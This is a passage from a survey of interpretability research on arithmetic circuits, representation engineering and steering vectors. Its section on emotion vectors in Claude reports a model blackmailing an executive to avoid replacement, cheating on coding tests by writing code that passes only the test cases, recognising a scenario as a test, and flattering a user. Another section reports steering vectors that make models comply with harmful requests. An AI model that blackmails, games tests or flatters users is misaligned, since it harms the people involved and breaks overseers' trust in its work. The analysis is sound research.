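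One network can also need both kinds of mechanism at once. Most English verbs form the past tense by a rule, but speakers have to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse this mathematically by labelling most training examples with a rule and the rest at random. Many of the models they study have enough capacity to fit every label, but in some, the training penalty that works best for learning the rule makes the model forget exceptions. Others can learn the rule and remember the exceptions equally well. In an experiment with images, the conflict was smaller in deeper networks, which learned their own representations.

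### Addition in full-size models

Full-size language models learn addition from ordinary text, so researchers have to work out which method they use. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. They traced the models' answers to a small share of neurons, many of which fire under a simple condition. One fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others depend on the remainder when a number is divided by some small value. Each neuron raises the scores of several possible results, and the right answer usually gets the highest total. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general algorithm or a memorised table.

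In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that GPT-J and two other models represent a number by its position along a straight line, which tracks its size, and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the line and circles form a helix. The models appear to add two numbers by combining their helices into one for the sum, much as the small network does in modular addition.

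For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 degrees after removing a full turn, which is the angle for numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the angle for 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so slight noise in the model could change the answer to 94 or 96, but the first circle shows that the last digit is 5.

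The two accounts overlap more than one would expect from their titles. A neuron that follows the circle repeating every 10 fires for sums with a particular last digit, so a researcher who sorts neurons by when they fire would call it a heuristic. Claude 3.5's parallel estimates for 36 + 59, one of the approximate sum and one of the last digit, would fit either account. The accounts differ on whether the neurons share a variable. If the neurons all read and write a common code for the sum, replacing that code should change every part of the answer consistently, but if they implement separate rules, there may be no such code to replace.

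Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence that models represent numbers as helices is fairly strong. When they replaced activations with the best-fitting helix, the models' answers were largely unchanged. Their evidence for the addition step is weaker, because they did not identify the exact operations that combine two helices into one. Neurons that each apply a local heuristic could combine them, just as such neurons appear to compute the board in Othello. The model would then be using heuristics to compute a variable that it represents as a helix.

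### Different circuits, same computation

Researchers often describe a mechanism by its circuit, the set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task to test whether different circuits are necessarily different mechanisms. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model has to predict D. The rule is the same for any words, but the experimenters varied how common the words were in the training data.

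They used an automatic method that removes connections one at a time when doing so barely changes the output. They ran it three times on each of five sets of words, four grouped by frequency and one mixed, in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, those for the rarest words kept 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. Someone comparing the connections in these circuits could have concluded that the model has extra ones for handling rare words.

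Further tests contradicted that conclusion. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency level also improved copying at the others. A core of connections shared by most levels achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words also showed that the activations were interchangeable. Even repeated runs at the same frequency level produced different circuits for the same computation. Makou and colleagues explain that a model can have several redundant routes to an answer, so the method keeps only some of them, and small differences in the inputs change which ones it keeps.

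The usual way of checking circuits hides this problem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections the method removed. In this study, that practice raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with keeping only the connections the method selected.

The study covers one simple task and mainly one method of finding circuits, so it doesn't show that different circuits are usually equivalent. Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which similar-looking repetition came from different internal processes. The two cases differ in how the circuits behave on inputs where the supposed mechanisms should disagree. In the Markov chain models, sequences from an unfamiliar chain are such inputs, because the general circuit predicts them well and the memorising one does not.

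## How representation engineering finds and tests concept directions

Researchers who look for concepts such as honesty or desperation in a model's activations usually define them by example, because these concepts have no equivalent of the rules of Othello, which specify the variables a model should track. They collect some texts that involve the concept and others that don't, then search the activations for a direction that separates the two groups.

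In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a two-part procedure. In reading, a researcher uses the direction to measure how strongly a concept is present. In control, the researcher changes activations along the direction and observes the effect on the model's behaviour.

Barenholtz notes that researchers first computed such differences on static word embeddings. Zou and colleagues credit Turner and others with steering language models by the difference between activations on individual prompts, and went further by combining many examples and setting out which experiments support which conclusions. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still describes the field in terms of the same two steps, and Barez and colleagues cover the approach among current methods.

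### From contrasting texts to a direction

The prompts have to make the concept relevant to what the model writes next. For a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues ask the model to consider how truthful a statement is. They end the prompt just before the answer and, by default, record the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as lying, they use one instruction that calls for the behaviour and one that doesn't, and record the activation at every token of the response. They typically need 5 to 128 examples.

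The simplest way to get a direction from these activations is the difference of means that Marks and Tegmark used for truth:

*v* = mean(*h* | concept) − mean(*h* | no concept)

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and position. Suppose that activations are lists of only two numbers and the concept is desperation. A researcher writes a desperate version and a neutral version of two stories:

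| Story | Activation | Reading along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed flight, desperate | (6, 2) | 14 |
| Delayed flight, neutral | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Lost ring, desperate | (2, 6) | 10 |
| Lost ring, neutral | (1, 5) | 7 |

The desperate stories average (4, 4) and the neutral ones average (2, 3), so *v* is (2, 1). The reading is again a weighted sum, with weights 2 and 1. Any cutoff between 7 and 10 separates the desperate stories from the neutral ones.

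Without the pairing, the vector would mostly measure the topic. If the researcher had used only the desperate flight story and the neutral ring story, *v* would be (6, 2) − (1, 5) = (5, −3). Along that direction, the neutral flight story would score 12 and the desperate ring story would score −8.

Zou and colleagues usually find the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. They apply it to the differences between paired activations and call the result a reading vector. In the example, the differences are (3, 1) for the flight and (1, 1) for the ring. A line through these two points would show only how the pairs differ from each other, so for behaviours they reverse the sign of every other difference. The line through the resulting points, (3, 1) and (−1, −1), runs along (2, 1), the same direction as before. With more pairs,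 the two methods can disagree. Principal component analysis also can't determine which end of the line means "desperate", so a researcher uses a few labelled examples to decide.

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

With α = 1, the neutral flight story moves from (3, 1) to (5, 2), and its reading rises from 7 to 12, the average for the desperate stories. A negative α lowers the reading. Adding the vector always changes the reading at that point by 5α, so only its later effects can show whether the model uses the direction.

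The size of a reading also depends on the overall geometry of a model's activations. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering raised readings for the target emotions in all nine models, but the increases ranged from under 20 to over 7,500. The paper attributes much of this spread to geometry rather than to how strongly the models represent emotion. Many researchers therefore express steering strength relative to the length of a typical activation, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long.

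A researcher can also remove the direction from an activation:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖²)*v*

Here *h*·*v* is the reading and ‖*v*‖² is 2² + 1² = 5. The desperate flight story becomes (0.4, −0.8) and the neutral one (0.2, −0.4). The two ring stories become (−2, 4) and (−1.8, 3.6). All four now have a reading of 0, but the remaining numbers still distinguish the flight stories from the ring stories.

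Adding a fixed vector shifts the activations in the same way for every input. Zou and colleagues got better control by running each input with two opposite prompts and using the difference between the activations as the vector. This takes extra computation, so they also trained small additions to the model's weights to produce a similar shift.

### Four kinds of test

Zou and colleagues distinguish correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery tests, which support different conclusions about a direction.

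Correlation tests check whether the reading predicts the concept in new examples, including examples unlike those that produced the vector. They are a form of probing and share its weaknesses. Zou and colleagues ran one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Three Llama-2 chat models averaged 32% accuracy when scored on the answer each model assigned the highest probability. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness reading instead gave 57–61%. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often know the right answer and are dishonest about it.

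However, part of the gain came from changing the question. The average rose to 47% when the models were asked to describe how truthful each answer was. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 50% this way, compared with 50–54% using the reading vectors. The activations may contain more information about truth than the usual scoring reveals, but this is far from showing that the models lie.

Manipulation tests strengthen or suppress the direction and compare the result with a baseline. Because the researcher makes the change, these tests provide evidence that the direction causes the effect. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which steering had produced each text agreed that the steering had shifted the emotional tone as intended. But the angry text was largely garbled profanity, while the joyful text stayed fluent.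 A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a good baseline is important. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers models towards positive or negative feeling and, in some experiments, adds random vectors of the same length for comparison. If the random vectors had the same effect, the content of the original direction would not explain it.

Termination tests remove the direction and measure how much worse the model performs, to find out whether the model needs it. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT this way and compared the results with those of removing random directions, a control that any termination test needs. Unchanged performance doesn't prove that the model never uses the direction, because a parallel mechanism may have taken over.

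Researchers use recovery tests to check whether the direction is sufficient. They remove the concept completely, restore only the component along *v*, and measure how much performance returns. Zou and colleagues compare this to rescue experiments in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene and then put a working copy back. In the toy example, adding 2.8*v* to (0.4, −0.8) restores the desperate flight story to (6, 2). Removing a concept completely is much harder in a real model, and any trace of it left elsewhere could explain the recovery. Zou and colleagues mainly ran correlation and manipulation tests.

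### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the same template to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a much larger scale in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, thoughts and dialogue.

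The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards. The "desperate" vector is the average for desperate stories minus the average across all the emotions, so it measures what distinguishes desperation from other emotions. The researchers used the same topics for every emotion for the same reason that the toy example paired its stories. To reduce other confounds, they removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, though their overall findings held without this step. Most of their results use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

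Sofroniew and colleagues ran their emotion vectors on a large collection of other documents, and each vector gave its highest readings on passages that fitted its emotion. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. This structure did not surprise the researchers, because they expected simple word embeddings to show a similar one.

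### Situations or emotional vocabulary

Banning the word "desperate" doesn't remove other words associated with desperation, such as those about lost jobs and bounced rent cheques. Barenholtz tested how much this vocabulary could explain, using 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication because Anthropic had not released the originals. Barenholtz represented each story only by the average of its static word embeddings. On new topics, directions computed from these averages identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Directions computed from the embeddings of the 12 emotion words alone were right 28–33% of the time. A vector that recognises emotions in stories that never name them could therefore be responding mostly to vocabulary.

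Prompts that barely differ in wording give better evidence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test in which a user says they took the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varies. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before Claude's reply goes up and the "calm" reading goes down.

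In a similar prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. Early layers show no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" reading is much higher for the dangerous 8,000-milligram dose, despite the user's cheerful words. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word embeddings can't be used to test cases like these.

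Claude's later layers also reflect negation and earlier context. At the emotion word, early layers give similar readings whether the user reports feeling the emotion or not feeling it. In later layers, the reading for the negated version falls almost to zero. In another comparison, the user says that their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. During that description, the "happy" reading in later layers still differs between the two versions.

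These readings follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, not a lasting mood. For eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one Claude would be expected to express, readings during Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with those just before it, but at only 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. Claude also has separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. Steering with the direction for "the other speaker is afraid" led Claude to offer reassurance. The same directions appear in dialogues between any two characters, so they aren't specific to Claude's persona.

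Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for emotions that a character feels but doesn't show. They built vectors from dialogues in which the context implied one emotion and the speaker displayed another. These vectors responded most strongly when people denied or deflected an emotion, and steering with the fear vector made a threatened character insist that they weren't afraid. Although the researchers had labelled the dialogues by hidden emotion, the vectors represented something closer to the act of hiding it.

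A second attempt used a probe trained on five kinds of dialogue. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of test dialogues, depending on the kind, but its highest readings on ordinary documents had little to do with emotion. A test on held-out examples of the same kinds would not have revealed this failure.

### What steering changed

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, for 4,032 choices in all. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The "blissful" reading on an activity's description had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score, and the "hostile" reading had a correlation of −0.74.

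They then steered the descriptions of only half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after a 212-point rise and 15% of the time after a 303-point fall. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's reading had predicted preferences.

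This experiment used a steering strength of 0.5, which may have changed how Claude interpreted the activities. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe helping to defraud elderly people, steering with "blissful" at 0.3 led it to call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the response no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preferences therefore probably occurred because steering distorted Claude's interpretation of the activity. Steering also had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although readings from other layers predicted preferences about equally well, so a direction that predicts preferences well may not be effective for steering.

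The experiments on misaligned behaviour used much weaker steering. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased version of the model, because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

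In another set of experiments, Claude attempts seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution can pass. It can admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. The table shows how often Claude blackmailed or cheated.

| Behaviour and steering strength | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario, 0.05 | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
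| Blackmail in one scenario, 0.05 | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on one coding task, 0.05 | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on one coding task, 0.05 | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Cheating across seven tasks, 0.1 | Desperate | About 5% | – | About 70% |
| Cheating across seven tasks, 0.1 | Calm | About 65% | – | About 10% |

These effects are large, and steering with other emotions gave different results. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and Claude then expressed few moral reservations in its reasoning. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, but stronger steering reduced it. At a strength of 0.1, Claude revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

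Steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. With "loving" added, Claude encouraged a user's belief that their paintings predicted the future, which the unsteered model had politely questioned.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation for such effects, based on experiments with three open models. Words that models use to refuse requests have different emotional associations from words they use to comply. Steering along an emotional direction could therefore make one set of words more probable without first affecting any evaluation of the situation.

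This might explain changes in refusal or sycophancy. It fits the cheating results less well, because adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating even where the text showed no sign of emotion. But in the blackmail scenario, the steered model's written reasoning became frantic. Claude's earlier reasoning influences what it writes next, so the vector may have led to blackmail by changing the wording.

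### Whether the vectors represent emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and are driven by internal representations of emotion concepts.

The researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything. They note that it has no body and that the same vectors apply to Claude, its users and fictional characters. They also found no lasting emotional state in the activations, though Claude could retrieve earlier emotional information through attention. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the study as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

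One objection is that these vectors are only part of the machinery for writing characters, which Claude learned from human text. Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept that origin. The vectors gave similar readings before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant, although this training raised readings for emotions such as "brooding" and lowered them for ones such as "playful". Sofroniew and colleagues reply that Claude does its work by playing a character, so machinery for modelling characters can affect what it does, and the steering results support this.

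The vectors clearly carry information, as a representation must, and the Tylenol prompts suggest that this information goes beyond vocabulary. Steering provides good evidence that Claude can use this information, since it generally changes behaviour in ways that fit the emotion, across several kinds of task. The steered model's response to the "heartwarming" fraud resembles the misrepresentation that Harding requires, because the model treated the activity as if it had a quality it lacked.

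The vectors' role without steering is less clear. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, those with higher "desperate" readings tended to produce more blackmail, but six is a small sample and the prompts may differ in other ways. Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced blackmail from 22% to zero, but this isn't a termination test, because subtraction shifts every activation by a fixed amount and can produce an unusually low "desperate" reading instead of just removing the desperation that was there.

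A termination test would hold the "desperate" reading at its level in neutral text and check whether blackmail falls below 22%. Such tests are possible, since Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others in which removing a single direction stopped models from refusing requests. If blackmail did fall, experimenters could run a recovery test by removing other traces of desperation and then restoring only the "desperate" component.

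The main blackmail and cheating experiments also compare emotion vectors with each other and with no steering, but not with random vectors of the same length. Different emotions have contrasting effects, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation, but random vectors would show how much arbitrary steering changes the blackmail and cheating rates. To test whether steering increases blackmail only by changing Claude's wording, experimenters could steer Claude only while it reads the emails, then have it continue from a fixed, unemotional passage of reasoning. If blackmail still rose, the change in wording could not be the whole cause.

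## When steering works without matching the model's own computation

Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail an executive, but this doesn't establish how the vector worked. It might have raised a quantity that Claude itself computes when it reads about a desperate situation, or it might have made blackmail more likely through a computation that Claude never performs without steering.

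The rule system for addition has the same ambiguity, because it answers 62 to 27 + 45 whether an engineer sets the carry to 0 or subtracts 10 from the final answer. Testing 21 + 43 distinguishes the two changes. The carry there is already 0, so setting it to 0 leaves the correct answer of 64, while subtracting 10 gives 54. A steering study that reports only whether the intended behaviour appeared does not include a test like this second sum.

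### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

Adding a direction to a model's activations can make the model less truthful, even when activations for truthful texts lie further along that direction than those for untruthful ones. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports such directions.

They studied the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction. For each head, they computed a difference-of-means direction and scored it by its AUC, the chance that a random answer with the concept has a higher reading than a random answer without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

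The experimenters then steered the heads that detected each concept well, one at a time and at more than 40 strengths. For each of the 15 model-concept pairs, they picked three heads where adding the direction strongly promoted the concept and three where it strongly suppressed it, then tested all 90 on new questions. One Qwen head detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of its direction made Qwen favour those answers less.

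A network can easily produce this pattern. Suppose that a concept raises one signal by 3 and a second, correcting signal by 1, and that the output depends on a score equal to the first signal minus the second. Texts with the concept then score 2 and other texts score 0. The correcting signal detects the concept perfectly, but adding to it lowers the score.

Torop and colleagues don't establish whether real heads work like this. They did find that adding an ordinary direction generally raised the readings in later heads that also detect the concept, while adding an inverted one lowered them, even before the model generated any text. The sign of this change distinguished the two kinds of direction with 82% accuracy. Using this sign to decide which directions to reverse improved a standard method of steering many heads at once in 27 of 30 experiments. The 45 inverted directions don't show how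 common such directions are, because the researchers picked the heads with the strongest effects, but the improvement suggests that they are common enough to matter.

### Where a concept is readable and where steering works

The layer where a probe best detects a feature can also differ from the layer where steering works best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they trained probes on audio or images and tested them on text. Accuracy peaked at the final layer, layer 27. They also steered each layer separately and used another model to score how strongly each of the 16,800 generated texts expressed the target emotion. The steering effect peaked at layer 20.

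Adding the "joy" vector at layer 27 raised the average joy score by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the score by 0.15, about seven times as much. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap because they compare layer 27 alone with four earlier layers steered together, which raised the score by 0.55.

The seven-layer gap also overstates how separate reading and steering are, because probes had already reached 95% of their peak accuracy by layer 20. Emotion is easy to read at layers 20 and 27, but after layer 27 the model only converts the activation into token scores, so no later layer can build on a change made there. Wang and colleagues found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23. They infer that steering works best after the representation has stabilized but before the model has selected particular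 words.

The other two models had gaps of ten and nine layers. In one of them, MiniCPM-o-4.5, the order was reversed, and the best layer for reading came before the best layer for steering. But steering four layers of MiniCPM together had no reliable effect, so the result that picked out its best steering layer may be little more than noise.

Steering at early layers can fail for a different reason. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) steered models towards particular next words. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but adding vectors at early layers had no effect on the answers.

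Billa found that the accuracy of the logit lens better predicts how strongly a model responds to steering. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an activation from an earlier layer. Its accuracy is the share of questions for which it ranks the right token first, and measuring it requires no training. Billa tested this on 24 families of questions, each with two possible kinds of answer. In each of five models, families with higher lens accuracy generally responded more to steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

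The explanation lies in how the output depends on the vector. If *C* is the final conversion, *h* the activation and *v* the vector, then approximately

*C*(*h* + *v*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*v*)

Steering therefore works when *C*(*v*) gives the target word a high score. Adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, near the model's final layer, made it continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method at layer 13 had no effect.

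This makes successful steering towards a word weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because a vector can promote "Paris" without changing anything else the model has computed about Big Ben. The correlations also depend partly on families where both lens accuracy and the steering effect are close to zero. Among families with lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two of the five models but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three. Billa also tested only single words, whereas an emotional tone builds up over a whole passage, which may be why Wang and colleagues steered best from earlier layers.

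### One direction for four tasks

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature's direction should keep its meaning at any strength. Chris Olah of Anthropic has stated the hypothesis as two principles: a stronger feature has a longer vector, and a combination of features is the sum of their vectors. Hewitt (2026) reports a counterexample to each in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

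Hewitt trained steering vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps until it produces the wanted behaviour. In the first experiment, a single direction steered for four different tasks when added at four different strengths. One task was to respond with negative sentiment to prompts about everyday subjects. In the second, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

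Hewitt interprets this as highly non-linear processing. A simple invented case suggests a more modest explanation for part of it. Suppose that each vector raises or lowers the scores of three tasks, and the model carries out whichever task scores highest:

| Vector added | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| *v*₂ | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| *v*₁ + *v*₂ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The scores add up exactly as the linear hypothesis predicts, yet the sum steers for a task that neither vector steers for alone. If one task's score starts higher but another's rises faster with steering strength, the second will eventually overtake the first. This explanation fits less well when one response could satisfy several tasks, because a response can have a negative tone and still satisfy other tasks. But even in the invented case, a researcher who saw *v*₁ steer for task 1 would be wrong to conclude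 that *v*₁ represents only task 1.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, also try to explain erratic steering without giving up the idea that models represent concepts linearly. They drop only the assumption that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, which can't hold when there are more concepts than dimensions. A vector averaged over many examples then differs from the ideal direction for any one input, and the difference contains parts of other concepts that may help or hinder the target concept, depending on the input. Gao and colleagues argue that a researcher can estimate how large these parts are in total, but not whether they will help. If they are right, a vector that works on one input and fails on the next doesn't refute linear representation.

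Hewitt sees no reason to consider an average of activations more natural than an optimised vector, since an average in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. Hewitt sees no reason to favour vectors from sparse autoencoders either. These points respond to the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural and so reveal little about features that models really use. Vectors trained by gradient descent also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and unnatural vectors to define it formally and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples.

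The reply is right that nobody should assume averaged vectors are natural. Steering quality is less relevant, because a vector can be an excellent control without resembling anything the model computes. For example, subtracting 10 from the answer controls the adder well. Optimisation also adjusts thousands of numbers, so it may find a direction that meets four requirements at once even if no ordinary text moves activations that way. Hewitt's results are therefore better evidence about the limits of steering than about the features models use in ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity in general.

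### Comparing steering with the model's own activations

Researchers could call an intervention natural if it recreates an activation that the model reaches on ordinary input, and they can test whether it does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first constructed a case where an edit changes a value that the model later uses, then checked whether ordinary steering works the same way.

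Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, and the rest is a single bit that also depends on their order. They used two different sets of rules for the bit. They then edited the activation at the token for the current bit to encode the opposite value, leaving the written token unchanged.

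If the model computes with the stored value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. The test used cases where the original and edited states lead to different next bits. The model's prediction followed the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under the other, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When the edit was kept but the next move was changed, the prediction usually changed to match.

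They also inserted an activation from another sequence whose next bit differed from the correct one for the current move. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the other sequence in 20%, so it usually wasn't copying a stored continuation. A second 7-billion-parameter model, from Mistral, followed the edited state in 93–94% of cases.

Shih and colleagues call such an editable value a register. One or two directions accounted for the whole effect, so the register was compact. Under one set of rules, a single attention connection carried 94% of the update, but under the other, no connection accounted for more than 24%. A model can therefore store a variable compactly and still spread the computation that uses it over many connections. The training explicitly taught these models to write down the state, so the experiment doesn't show that models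 have such registers for other tasks.

The ordinary steering method in this study was the function vector. To make one for translation into Spanish, a researcher gives the model prompts with ten example pairs, such as "dog" with "perro", followed by a new word. The researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads over many such prompts and combines the averages into one vector. The researcher then adds this vector to prompts where the pairs are shuffled and checks whether the model translates correctly again.

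In the register task, a function vector produced the target next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But the two edits changed the activation in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. At most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the space that held the register. The vector therefore did not write a register value directly, though later layers might still have converted it into one.

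Shih and colleagues then tested two language tasks, converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating into Spanish in Llama. If steering recreates the activation that a correct prompt produces, inserting that activation directly should work, and so should a vector no longer than the natural difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt. They measured how much each intervention favoured the right answer, on a scale where 1 is the effect of inserting the correct prompt's activations at the steering layer and every later one:

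| Intervention on the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector, working length | 0.54 | 0.82 |

When steering worked, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering succeeded in both cases without recreating the model's own activation at that layer. By this standard, vectors built from averages can be as unnatural as Hewitt's optimised ones.

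Further tests suggest that the vectors partly promoted specific words. When the experimenters changed which label counted as the answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not switch with them. Among vectors of the same length, only the right function vector had much effect in Llama. In Qwen, the function vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one, although a random vector did worse.

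The one-layer replacement may have failed simply because the shuffled examples were still in the prompt, so later layers could read them again and undo the change. The information that identifies the task might also be spread over several layers or positions. Shih and colleagues accept both possibilities. They tested only one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there. Their results therefore show that a vector can steer successfully without restoring a natural activation, but not how often vectors do restore one.

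In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla looked for correspondence using a sparse autoencoder. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the autoencoder should break the vector down into features for that concept. Across 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the activation replacements, because missing or badly labelled features could also cause such failures.

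### How a refusal vector takes effect

Researchers can also trace what a steering vector does after they add it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for vectors that make models refuse harmless requests or, with the sign reversed, comply with harmful ones. They compared steered and unsteered runs of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to find the connections that carry the effect. In each model, about a tenth of the connections could reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on the choice of next token.

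In Gemma and Llama, a difference-of-means vector and two kinds of trained vector pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but acted through largely the same connections. The connections identified for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern across 36 behaviours in Llama 2. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that had distinct directions but performed similarly. Because several different vectors can work, a vector's success doesn't show that it is the model's own direction for the concept.

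Cheng and colleagues then blocked parts of the refusal vector's effect. Attention uses scores to determine how much each earlier position contributes and values to determine what information it contributes. The table shows how much of the steering effect disappeared on average.

| What the experimenters blocked | Loss |
|---|---|
| Changes to attention scores | 8.8% |
| Changes to attention values | 64.0% |
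| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2% |

The steering vector mostly changes what information attention passes on and has little effect on where that information comes from. To refuse a harmful request without steering, a model presumably has to pick out the harmful part. Steering could plausibly bypass that step, because the experimenters added the vector at every position. The study traced only steered runs, so it doesn't directly compare steered refusals with ordinary ones. Showing that steering triggers the model's usual refusal mechanism would require the same tracing for ordinary refusals.

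The researchers also decoded what the vector contributes through individual heads. This produced recognisable words, such as "prohibition" and "safety" in Gemma, even for a vector that decoded to unrelated fragments as a whole. One Gemma head worked against the steering, and its contribution decoded to recognisable words about harm only when the researchers reversed its sign. This resembles the inverted directions that Torop and colleagues found.

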